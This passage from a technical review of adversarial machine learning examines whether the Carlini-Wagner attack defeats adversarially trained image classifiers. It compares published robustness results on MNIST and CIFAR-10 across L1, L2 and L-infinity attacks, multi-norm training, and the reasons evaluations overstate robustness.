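Broader statements are easier to find. Katzir and Elovici write that the CW attack can "to this day defeat most, if not all, known defense mechanisms", and they describe it as a set of attacks with no known defence. Taken literally, this includes adversarial training, but the 2016 paper they cite for the attack tested it on only one defence. They are more moderate when they discuss adversarial training itself. They say it makes models more resilient than undefended ones, but that it is hard to scale to large images, that training on weak attacks doesn't protect against strong ones, and that finding new adversarial examples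 for a trained network is fairly easy. All three criticisms are reasonable, but none shows that adversarial training is completely broken.

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) comes closer to making the claim. It lists adversarial training among early defences that new attacks soon broke, citing Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper on single-step training, but it does not say that CW was the attack responsible. The statement is correct for single-step training at large perturbation budgets, as iterated FGSM and PGD showed. It would be misleading if applied to the multi-step training that later went by the same name.

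Some sources word the claim more carefully. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) accurately credits Carlini and Wagner with showing that "many apparent defenses fail" under stronger or better-tuned attacks. Some experiments also show CW doing real damage to adversarially trained networks. For example, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports poor results under CW for networks trained with large budgets. Such results are better evidence about whether CW breaks adversarial training than the breaks of distillation or the detectors.

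Carlini's own assessment of adversarial training was much more favourable than the sweeping claim. In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, he called it the "first class of effective defenses" and left the slide for the second class blank.

He also compared what "broken" means in different fields, crediting the comparison to the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers may design a cipher to limit an attacker's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider it broken if the chance rises to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defence may let the attacker succeed half the time, and people call it broken only when the attacker always succeeds. Adversarial training was never secure by the cryptographers' standard, but the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was not broken by the looser one, since PGD fooled it on about half the images.

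## The Carlini-Wagner attack on adversarially trained classifiers

Researchers have run two different experiments on adversarially trained networks and called both "CW". The original attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, with no upper limit on its size, and should succeed on nearly every image whatever the defence. The other experiment uses PGD to maximise the CW loss, the gap between logits, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. This second attack can fail, and the share of images on which it fails is the robust accuracy under that attack.

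### Two attacks under one name

The fixed-budget version keeps only the CW loss, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls a margin loss, and replaces the rest of the original attack:

| | Original CW attack | PGD with the CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | smallest change that alters the label | largest lead for a wrong class within the budget |
| Size of the change | penalised, but unlimited | limited by projection after each step |
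| Search for the constant c | yes | no |
| Result for each image | a distance | success or failure |
| Usual cost per image | tens of thousands of gradients | 30 or 40 gradients |

PGD with the CW loss and the original Carlini-Wagner attack can give opposite results on the same image. On the two-pixel classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, PGD fails, while the original attack succeeds by exceeding the budget.

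Papers do not always make clear which attack they used. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* lists an attack called "C&W∞" in its results tables and explains in an appendix that this is PGD with the CW loss in place of the usual one. In that version, the confidence κ is only a constant subtracted from the loss, so it does not affect which altered image the attack selects.

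### The CW loss within a fixed budget

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the CW loss on their own networks. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps, the network kept 94.0% accuracy. Ordinary PGD with the same number of steps and one start reduced it to 93.2%, so the CW loss made the attack slightly weaker. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 89.3%. Extra steps and restarts affected accuracy much more here than the choice of loss.

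On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the network kept 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps with the CW loss and 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD. The CW loss did slightly less damage despite having more steps. A one-point difference is too small to mean much, but these results don't support the idea that CW succeeds where PGD fails.

Mądry and colleagues also tried κ = 50 on MNIST. Accuracy was 93.9%, almost the same as before, as one would expect when an attack succeeds by giving a wrong class the highest score, whatever the margin. The larger κ made slightly more difference in transfer attacks, lowering accuracy from 97.0% to 96.4% when they built the examples on a second network trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, examples made with the CW loss transferred poorly, leaving 78.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for seven-step PGD.

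An undefended network of the same wide design kept only 3.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, so 46.8% is nowhere near a complete break, though the defended network is still far from secure.

### Networks trained with larger budgets

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* reports a less favourable result for adversarial training. It proposes friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD when or soon after the predicted label changes, so the network learns from mildly adversarial images instead of the worst ones. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 and tested them at 8/255, or about 0.031. They report that as the training budget grew, accuracy rose under PGD but fell under PGD with the CW loss, where it was poor for training budgets above about 0.075.

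This divergence must come mostly from friendly training. The same paper reports that standard adversarial training basically fails at training budgets above 0.06, where the model's accuracy drops sharply under both attacks.

The paper's explanation is that the two losses have different gradients, so the two attacks find different kinds of adversarial example. A network that learns from many PGD examples may then be poorly prepared for the CW ones. Its own results on larger networks allow a partial check, because they cover training budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. TRADES and MART, in the table below, are variants of adversarial training with extra loss terms. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. Each cell gives robust accuracy at about 8/255 for the smaller training budget,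 then for the larger one:

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | CW loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 46.13% → 49.86% | 46.82% → 48.65% |
| Friendly with TRADES | 55.98% → 57.12% | 54.29% → 54.36% |
| Friendly with TRADES, larger network | 57.17% → 58.39% | 55.43% → 55.89% |
| Friendly with MART | 57.89% → 59.13% | 52.28% → 52.85% |
| Friendly with MART, larger network | 58.57% → 59.82% | 52.73% → 53.01% |

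Doubling the training budget never reduced accuracy under the CW loss in these pairs, but it helped less than under PGD, and with TRADES the gain was close to zero. Since 16/255 is only about 0.063, accuracy could still fall at larger budgets, but the paper's general claim that networks lose accuracy against CW as the training budget grows is too strong.

The explanation is incomplete. Both attacks search the same perturbation set, and a test budget of 8/255 lies well inside a training budget of 0.1. If training had made the network correct throughout the larger set, neither attack could succeed. When the CW loss finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the PGD score overestimates robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can be no higher than the lower of the two scores, so a network whose score rises under PGD but falls under the CW loss may not have become more robust.

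Every network trained on ordinary PGD examples also has a mismatch between training and test. This includes the original network by Mądry and colleagues, on which the CW loss was one point weaker than PGD. On other networks in the paper's comparison, the CW loss was stronger. It left accuracy 1.4 and 3.8 points lower than PGD did on networks from two methods that make the training attack harder over time, and 4.6 points lower on the published MART network (53.67% against 58.24%). Something besides the mismatch must therefore determine the size of the gap.

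A likelier cause is the way the two losses treat the wrong classes. Write z for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class. The gradient of the usual loss is then

∇L = Σ pⱼ · ∇(zⱼ − z_y), summed over all wrong classes j

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss includes a term for every wrong class, weighted by that class's probability, while the gradient of the CW loss includes only the most probable wrong class. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so both gradients have the same signs and PGD takes identical steps with either loss. The gradients also agree when one wrong class is much more probable than the others.

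The cross-entropy loss and the CW loss can push a pixel in opposite directions when several wrong classes are about equally probable. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog 40% for dog, 22% for cat and 19% for each of two other classes. Brightening one pixel raises the cat logit relative to the dog logit at a rate of 10, and lowers the other two at the same rate. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for this pixel is 2.2 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −1.6, so PGD darkens it. With the CW loss, PGD brightens it, because cat is the most probable wrong class. The cat logit trails the dog logit by about 0.60, and the other two trail it by about 0.74. With a budget of 0.065, PGD can close a gap of up to 0.65, so it changes the label to "cat" with the CW loss but leaves it as "dog" with the cross-entropy loss.

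If this is the cause, the CW loss should gain an advantage as networks become less confident. Training with larger budgets probably lowers confidence, because the altered images are harder to classify. Researchers could check by measuring the networks' confidence, or by training a network with the CW loss inside PGD and seeing whether the gap disappears. Either way, an evaluator should attack with both losses and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

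### From distances to robust accuracy

To see how the original attack's distances convert into robust accuracy, take ten test images with invented minimum L2 distances, sorted from smallest to largest, for two networks:

- Undefended: 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28
- Adversarially trained: 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.95, 1.15, 1.60

The trained network already mislabels one unaltered image, which therefore has a distance of 0. For every other image on both networks, an ideal minimum-distance attack finds an adversarial example, so an evaluator who reported only success rates would see no difference between the two. To get robust accuracy at some budget, count the images whose distance is greater than that budget:

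| L2 budget | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

On a plot of accuracy against budget, each network's line drops ten points at every distance in its list. The undefended network starts at 100% and falls steeply, reaching zero at a budget of 0.28. The trained network starts at 90%, stays there until 0.15, and then declines gradually to zero at 1.60. The lines cross at 0.07, so the undefended network is more accurate only when attackers are limited to changes smaller than that.

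The area under each staircase equals the mean distance, 0.14 for the undefended network and 0.66 for the trained one. The mean therefore combines robustness at every budget, including irrelevant ones. If the last image needed a change of 3.60 instead of 1.60, the trained network's mean would rise to 0.86, but its accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would still be 60%.

A real attack may miss the smallest change, so robust accuracy calculated from CW distances is only an upper bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, calculate a lower bound on the minimum distance by dividing the margin by the fastest rate at which it can fall. For the two-pixel classifier, this gives 1/5 = 0.2 in L2, the same distance that CW finds. This rate is hard to compute in large networks, so they estimate it from sampled gradients, which gives a useful score but not a guaranteed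 lower bound.

### The original attack on trained networks

Rony and colleagues made this conversion with real networks. They ran the untargeted L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at the same full length as in their timing tests. On each dataset they compared an undefended network, a network published by Mądry's group, and one that they had trained themselves on examples from DDN, their faster minimum-distance attack. CW succeeded on 100% of the images in all six cases:

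| Dataset and L2 budget | Network | Mean distance | Median distance | Accuracy under CW | Accuracy under the best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | Undefended | 1.40 | 1.41 | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | Mądry | 2.08 | 2.11 | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | DDN-trained | 2.52 | 2.61 | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Undefended | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Mądry | 0.691 | 0.605 | 57.1% | 56.1% |
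| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | DDN-trained | 0.886 | 0.825 | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The last column keeps the smallest change that CW, DDN or DeepFool found for each image.

The CIFAR-10 rows are the most direct evidence against the claim that CW fully breaks adversarial training. Within a budget of 0.5, the attack fooled the undefended network on almost every image but left Mądry's network with 57.1% accuracy. Adversarial training made the mean distance about five times as large, while defensive distillation had less than doubled it on CIFAR-10.

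The MNIST result is less dramatic because even the undefended network kept 42.1% accuracy at the chosen budget. All the networks became less accurate as the budget grew. At an L2 budget of 2.0, the best of the three attacks left the undefended MNIST network with 9.2% accuracy, Mądry's with 38.6% and the DDN-trained one with 74.8%. On CIFAR-10 at 1.0, the figures were 0%, 24.4% and 39.9%. An attacker with a large enough budget can reduce any network's accuracy to zero, but the changes to the image eventually stop being slight. Rony and colleagues show one image of a 0 that had to become a recognisable 6 before the DDN-trained network changed its label. On CIFAR-10, most adversarial examples still looked like the original object, so the networks could still improve a lot there.

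The DDN-trained networks did best, but the comparison between training methods isn't fair, because Rony and colleagues trained and tested them on L2 changes, while Mądry's networks had trained on L-infinity changes. Their method trains on examples from a minimum-distance attack. At each training step, they ran DDN for 100 iterations and limited the resulting change to an L2 length of 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained on clean images for 200 epochs and used DDN examples only for the last 30. The resulting network classified 89.0% of clean images correctly, slightly more than Mądry's 87.3%.

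On Mądry's MNIST network, DDN found smaller changes than CW on average, although it failed completely on 0.4% of the images. Taking the best of the three attacks' results for each image, instead of CW's alone, reduced the mean distance from 2.08 to 1.69, or 19%, and accuracy from 73.0% to 67.3%. The same step reduced the mean by only about 1% on the undefended MNIST network and 5% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training can evidently make CW miss the smallest possible change by more than the 11.6% that Carlini and colleagues measured under L-infinity on a very small undefended network. The threshold-like filters in the first layer of Mądry's MNIST network may be part of the reason, since they give an attacker no gradient to follow at many pixels.

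DeepFool's results show how badly success rates can mislead. The mean distance of its successful changes rose from 1.97 against the undefended MNIST network to 4.96 against Mądry's adversarially trained one, and accuracy within the budget of 1.5 rose from 81.8% to 93.1%. But DeepFool's success rate also rose, from 75.4% of images to 91.6%, which on its own would suggest that adversarial training made the network easier to fool.

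### Near-zero accuracy without a budget

Some published figures appear to show that CW breaks adversarial training. In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) reports that under the L2 version of CW with κ = 0, adversarially trained networks kept 22.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on MNIST, compared with 8.5% and 0.8% for undefended networks.

Lindqvist gives a budget for PGD and FGSM, but for CW lists only the number of search steps, the number of iterations and the confidence. The attack code came from CleverHans, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which describes an earlier version, lists no parameter that would limit the size of a CW change. Lindqvist's threat model describes the changes as "Lₚ-constrained", but the paper states no limit for CW and reports no distances. Readers therefore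 can't work out robust accuracy at any budget from these results, and the 5.0% means only that the search failed on one image in twenty.

The networks were also trained with a weak form of the defence. Lindqvist used small networks and the older method of Kurakin and colleagues, which mixes clean and adversarial images. The paper does not use the method of Mądry and colleagues as a baseline because that method needs larger networks. So even with a budget, the figures would not show how CW performs against the networks in the previous comparison.

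Several other results suggest that the attacks were not working properly. The targeted L2 attack reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, although Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks had succeeded on every image against similar undefended networks. A fault in the setup seems a more likely explanation than Lindqvist's, which is that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones. PGD with a budget of 0.3 left the undefended MNIST network with 90.7% accuracy, the same as FGSM, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reduced an undefended network to 6.4% with FGSM alone. The L-infinity version of CW left a higher accuracy on the undefended MNIST network (94.2%) than on the adversarially trained one (75.8%). Results for "CW" depend on the code and settings as well as the algorithm. *AttackBench* compared more than 100 attack implementations and found that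 very few outperformed the rest.

Lindqvist's own defence, Target Training, keeps 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same unlimited attack. This score must also come from failed searches. The defence trains on two copies of each image, one with the usual label and one with an extra label, then adds the two probabilities. Lindqvist tried to get around this by attacking the network before the addition. This attack can stop almost at once, because it counts moving from the usual label to the extra one as a success, even though the full network treats both as the same class. An attacker could fix this by changing CW to ignore the extra label of the correct class. The comparison with adversarial training's 22.8% is therefore weak evidence of which defence is more robust.

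Lindqvist calls adversarial training one of the few "undefeated defenses", though someone who saw only the table could easily conclude that the CW attack broke it.

### Networks trained on FGSM examples

PGD fully breaks networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets, but it is less clear whether CW does too. Mądry and colleagues give no CW results for their FGSM-trained networks, and Lindqvist did not test CW on one. However, PGD reduced the accuracy of both of Mądry's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0% at a budget of 8/255, so essentially every test image has an adversarial example within that L-infinity distance. A perfect L-infinity version of CW would therefore find changes at least as small. If a real run returned larger ones, the attack would have failed to find the smallest changes that work.

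The same results are much weaker evidence about the L2 version of CW. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. PGD's success therefore guarantees only that an adversarial example exists within an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the budget of 0.5 that Rony and colleagues used. CW would probably find much closer ones, but measuring these networks' accuracy at 0.5 would require running it.

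## Perturbations outside the set used in training

Adversarial training trains a network against one set of perturbations, but an attacker can choose a perturbation outside that set. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Many perturbations that are small in L0, L1 or L2 fall outside that set, and the network was very vulnerable to them.

### Why one norm does not cover another

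An L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an L2 budget of 1.5 each allow changes to an MNIST image that the other forbids. Under the L-infinity budget, an attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives an L2 length of √784 × 0.3 = 8.4, but cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3. Under the L2 budget, an attacker can turn two black pixels fully white, a change of length √2 ≈ 1.41, but can change at most 25 pixels by 0.3 each. The L-infinity set contains every change of L2 length up to 0.3 but not every longer one, so even a perfect defence against the L-infinity set does not guarantee robustness at a larger L2 budget.

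Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data, a network that resists changes in the norm it trained on cannot also resist changes in another norm. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is usually +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.02 for class A and −0.02 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1.

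L-infinity changes of 0.04 don't affect a classifier that uses only the strong feature, but an attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time. An L1 change of 2 hardly affects its sum, which averages 200, but an L-infinity change of 0.04 to every weak feature shifts the sum by 400 and lowers accuracy to 2.3%.

No classifier can avoid this trade-off. If the strong feature indicates class A and the weak ones indicate class B, the input could be an A after the L-infinity attack or a B after the L1 attack, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label. Real images are more complicated, so this proves only that such a trade-off can exist, and experiments are needed to measure its size on real data.

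Protection can also end abruptly when an attack uses the same norm as training but a larger budget. In *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018) found that PGD left Mądry's MNIST network with 93.71% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and 0.02% at 0.4.

### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the CW attack to L1. Their elastic-net attack (EAD) adds an L1 term to the CW objective:

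minimise c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is the CW loss, and setting β to 0 gives the L2 version of CW. The squared L2 penalty is almost zero for tiny changes, so CW tends to spread its changes over many pixels. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of a change, so it discourages tiny changes more.

For the two-pixel classifier at (0.5, 0.5), CW lowers a by 0.12 and b by 0.16. With β = 0.5, the optimal change that reaches the boundary lowers a by 0.08 and b by 0.19. Once β reaches 1.5, the attack leaves a unchanged and lowers b by 0.25, which is the smallest possible L1 change.

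EAD gets this effect with an extra step after each gradient step. It resets every pixel within β of its original value and moves the rest back towards their original values by β. Chen and colleagues dropped CW's tanh formula because changing β hardly affected the results when they used it.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, used EAD against Mądry's MNIST network. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images on three undefended networks of the same design, then tried them on the defended one, so these were transfer attacks. For CW and EAD they varied κ, the margin by which a wrong class must lead. For PGD they chose the smallest budget that gave the highest success rate. The untargeted results were:

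| Attack | κ | Success rate | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| CW | 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| CW | 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| EAD | 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD | 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD | 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD | none | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

EAD did better than CW at every κ, with smaller L1 changes. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, EAD succeeded on up to 98.5% of images, CW on 92.9% and PGD on 68.5%.

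In the third row, CW fooled a PGD-trained network on 99.1% of images, but this does not show that CW fully breaks adversarial training. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.94, three times the limit used in training, and the mean L2 length of 5.60 is also large for MNIST. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's changes are nevertheless hard to see, and their pictures do look cleaner than PGD's at a similar L-infinity size. But they base this on a few example images, and they chose κ = 10 for the comparison, a setting at which EAD succeeded only 39.9% of the time.

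They also tried to widen the network's protection by retraining it with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3, accuracy was 98.16% on clean images and 91.14% under the training attack. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, and every larger budget gave either 11.35% or 10.28%. These are the shares of 1s and 7s in the MNIST test set, so each of these networks had evidently learned to give every image the same label.

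At budgets of 0.5 and above, failure was inevitable because the attacker can turn every image grey. The failure at 0.4 may be due more to the training than to the task. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier that rounds pixels to black or white and compares the image with a learned model of each digit. On half of the test images, it resisted all their L-infinity attacks up to 0.44, although its design blocks ordinary gradients, which may have weakened those attacks. In any case, a larger L-infinity budget can't defend against EAD, because EAD's examples typically change some pixel by 0.8 or more.

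### The L2 result that did not hold up

Mądry and colleagues tested their L-infinity-trained MNIST network against PGD with an L2 limit. They reported "quite good accuracy" even at a budget of 4.5, where they thought the altered digits could confuse a person. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly reported 92.68% accuracy at a budget of 4. If these figures were right, L-infinity training would protect against L2 changes far better than the geometry of the two norms guarantees.

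Decision-based attacks, which use only the label the network outputs, showed that they were wrong. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping the image misclassified at each step. Schott and colleagues also introduced the Pointwise Attack, which adds random black and white pixels until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one for as long as the image stays misclassified.

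They ran these and many other attacks on the network from Mądry's public MNIST challenge and on an undefended one. Each cell gives the median distance to an adversarial example, then the accuracy within the budget:

| Attack | Budget | Undefended | Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L2, 1.5 | 1.1; 13% | 4.8; 88% |
| DeepFool | L2, 1.5 | 1.2; 18% | 9.0; 91% |
| Boundary Attack | L2, 1.5 | 1.2; 21% | 1.4; 37% |
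| Best of all L2 attacks | L2, 1.5 | 1.1; 8% | 1.4; 35% |
| Random black and white pixels | L0, 12 | 44; 91% | 13.5; 56% |
| Pointwise Attack | L0, 12 | 9; 19% | 4; 0% |
| Best of all L-infinity attacks | L-infinity, 0.3 | 0.08; 0% | 0.34; 88% |

On the undefended network, the Boundary Attack was slightly weaker than PGD. On Mądry's network, it reduced the median L2 distance from 4.8 to 1.4. Schott and colleagues conclude that the L2 and L0 changes needed to fool Mądry's network are as small as for undefended networks. This slightly overstates the L2 result, since Mądry's network kept 35% accuracy under L2 attacks, well above the undefended network's 8%. For L0, the conclusion is too favorable to Mądry's network, which was easier to fool than the undefended one, even with random pixels.

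The L0 results also bound L2 robustness. The Pointwise Attack fooled Mądry's network on essentially every image by altering at most 12 pixels. No pixel can change by more than 1, so these changes have an L2 length of at most √12, or about 3.5. Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 4 is therefore close to zero, although the network's accuracy against PGD at that budget was 92.68%.

Rony and colleagues' L2 results for a MNIST network from Mądry's group probably also overstate robustness, because all three of their attacks follow gradients. The strongest attack left 67.3% accuracy at a budget of 1.5. If this was the same network as above, or a similar one, the true accuracy is probably about half that.

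Tramèr and Boneh explain why PGD missed these examples. For black pixels, the threshold filters in the network's first layer stay off throughout the L-infinity perturbation set, so the loss there is flat but smooth. An L2 attacker can push a few black pixels past the threshold, but the gradient for these pixels is zero until they cross it, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward the larger change that would switch a filter on. This gradient masking affects only attacks that leave the perturbation set used in training. The Boundary Attack does not need the gradient, and it starts from a point already past the threshold.

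Tramèr and Boneh found the same weakness in a network they trained with L-infinity PGD. At an L2 budget of 2, the network kept 11.3% accuracy under the best of several attacks, including CW and the Boundary Attack, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network.

Another published result looks even worse for Mądry's network but is much weaker evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 1.10%, but they give only the number of iterations, 5,000, and no distance limit. In the same test, the undefended network kept 32.39% accuracy, partly because the attack sometimes failed to find a misclassified starting image. They also report 0.01% accuracy for Mądry's network under EAD, again without a distance limit. The 92.68% under PGD does have a distance limit, so comparing it with either figure doesn't show how robust accuracy changed.

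### Does stopping the L2 attack stop the others?

Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop their other attacks, and they advised defenders to test robustness under L2. This has some basis for L0, because the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that the L2 attack left Mądry's MNIST network with 85.53% accuracy at a budget of 4, even though almost every image has an adversarial example within that budget that changes at most 12 pixels. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps with a single, large value of c, so a fuller search would probably have found more adversarial examples.

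The L0 version of CW follows the same gradients and might well have failed too. The statement would then be true of Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, but a defender who relied on it would overlook the Pointwise Attack.

A network trained against L2 changes can still fail against L-infinity changes of the usual size. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on L2 changes of up to 2. Its accuracy was 0.4% under L-infinity attacks at 0.3, but averaged 46.7% over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, which implies an average of about 70% for L1 and L2. This is unsurprising, because robustness to L2 changes of 2 guarantees robustness only to L-infinity changes of 2/28, or about 0.07. Tramèr and Boneh did not use the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but if run well, it should fool this network with changes of 0.3 or less on nearly every image.

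The advice to test a defense in one norm was more reasonable for defensive distillation, its original subject. Distillation hardly increased the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example in any norm, so a test in one norm was enough to show that it failed. Adversarial training does increase this distance, but by different amounts in different norms.

### Training against several norms

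Defenders can fairly reply that such attacks don't refute a claim limited to L-infinity changes. All of Schott and colleagues' L-infinity attacks together still left 88% accuracy at 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues did call for better measures of perceptual similarity in future work. But this reply doesn't apply to the remark about L2 robustness, which was itself a claim about changes outside the set used in training.

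A more ambitious defense is to train on several kinds of perturbation at once, which Tramèr and Boneh tried in two ways. For each image, the "max" strategy runs one attack per kind of perturbation and trains on the most damaging result, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the results. Ordinary PGD is slow under L1 because its steepest step alters only one pixel, so they designed SLIDE, an attack that alters many of the most influential pixels at once.

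They scored each network against an attacker who may pick whichever kind of change works for each image. Accuracy against this attacker is called union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 combined with either an L1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8) or rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels:

| Training | Union accuracy, L-infinity and L1 | Union accuracy, L-infinity and rotation |
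|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 only, or rotation only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| "Avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| "Max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both kinds of change clearly helps, but it involves a trade-off. Separate networks trained on L-infinity and L1 changes kept 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, respectively, against the kind they were trained on. Without a trade-off, a single network could therefore have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the "max" network fell 5.1 points short. Across the experiments, the extra error was usually 5–10 points. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

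The results on MNIST were worse. Networks trained separately on L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations resisted them well, but the best network trained on all three had a union accuracy of only about 50%. It had learned thresholds that stop L-infinity attacks and hide the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks, so its training loss made it look more robust than it was. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found that "max" and "avg" training on MNIST often led to masked gradients. The paper reports that most earlier methods could defend against only two of the three norms at a time.

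*S2O* (2026) introduces a method that adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. The paper claims that combining this method with an earlier multi-norm method gives the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that robust accuracy falls when attackers may use all three norms, although more training data helps.

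Union robustness scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers do not all define "union" the same way. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks. An average can hide a complete failure in one norm. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network trained only on L-infinity changes averaged 38.2% accuracy over three norms, but its accuracy was 6.8% against an attacker who could choose any of the three.

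### Attackers without a norm

Critics answer that real attackers don't keep to any norm. Sharma and Chen called the L-infinity limit in Mądry's challenge "an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". Training on more norms only partly meets this objection, since an attacker can combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh tested "max" networks against attackers who split their budget between a rotation and L-infinity noise. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L1 and L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

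The choice of norm may matter less on undefended networks for colour images than the MNIST results suggest. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three L1 attacks on undefended CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks while limiting the change to any one pixel value. The tightest limit they found that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate was no more than 32/255 in any of 18 settings. In 11 of them it was 8/255 or less, which is within the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. These attacks could spread their changes out and still succeed. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks, so these findings don't show that L-infinity training would stop L1 attacks.

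Robust accuracy under a norm limit doesn't measure how safe a deployed system is, as critics have pointed out. A low score still shows a weakness, because an unrestricted attacker can use small changes too. Removing the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because every classifier would then fail.

It is better to base the perturbation set on what the attacker can actually do, as Biggio and colleagues did when they let the attacker only add keywords to a PDF file. The min-max objective works with any such set if the developer has an attack that can search it well. This is easy for small rotations and shifts, where Tramèr and Boneh could test every combination on a grid. No comparable search exists for most of the changes a real attacker can make.

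## Why evaluations of defences overstate robustness

Published robustness figures are often too high, even for the perturbation set a defence was designed to resist. Researchers typically test a new defence with attacks designed for other networks. The attacks fail because part of the defence stops them from working properly, but the researchers conclude that few adversarial examples exist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training went through some of the same re-examinations, and its main claims survived.

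### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model of each original paper.

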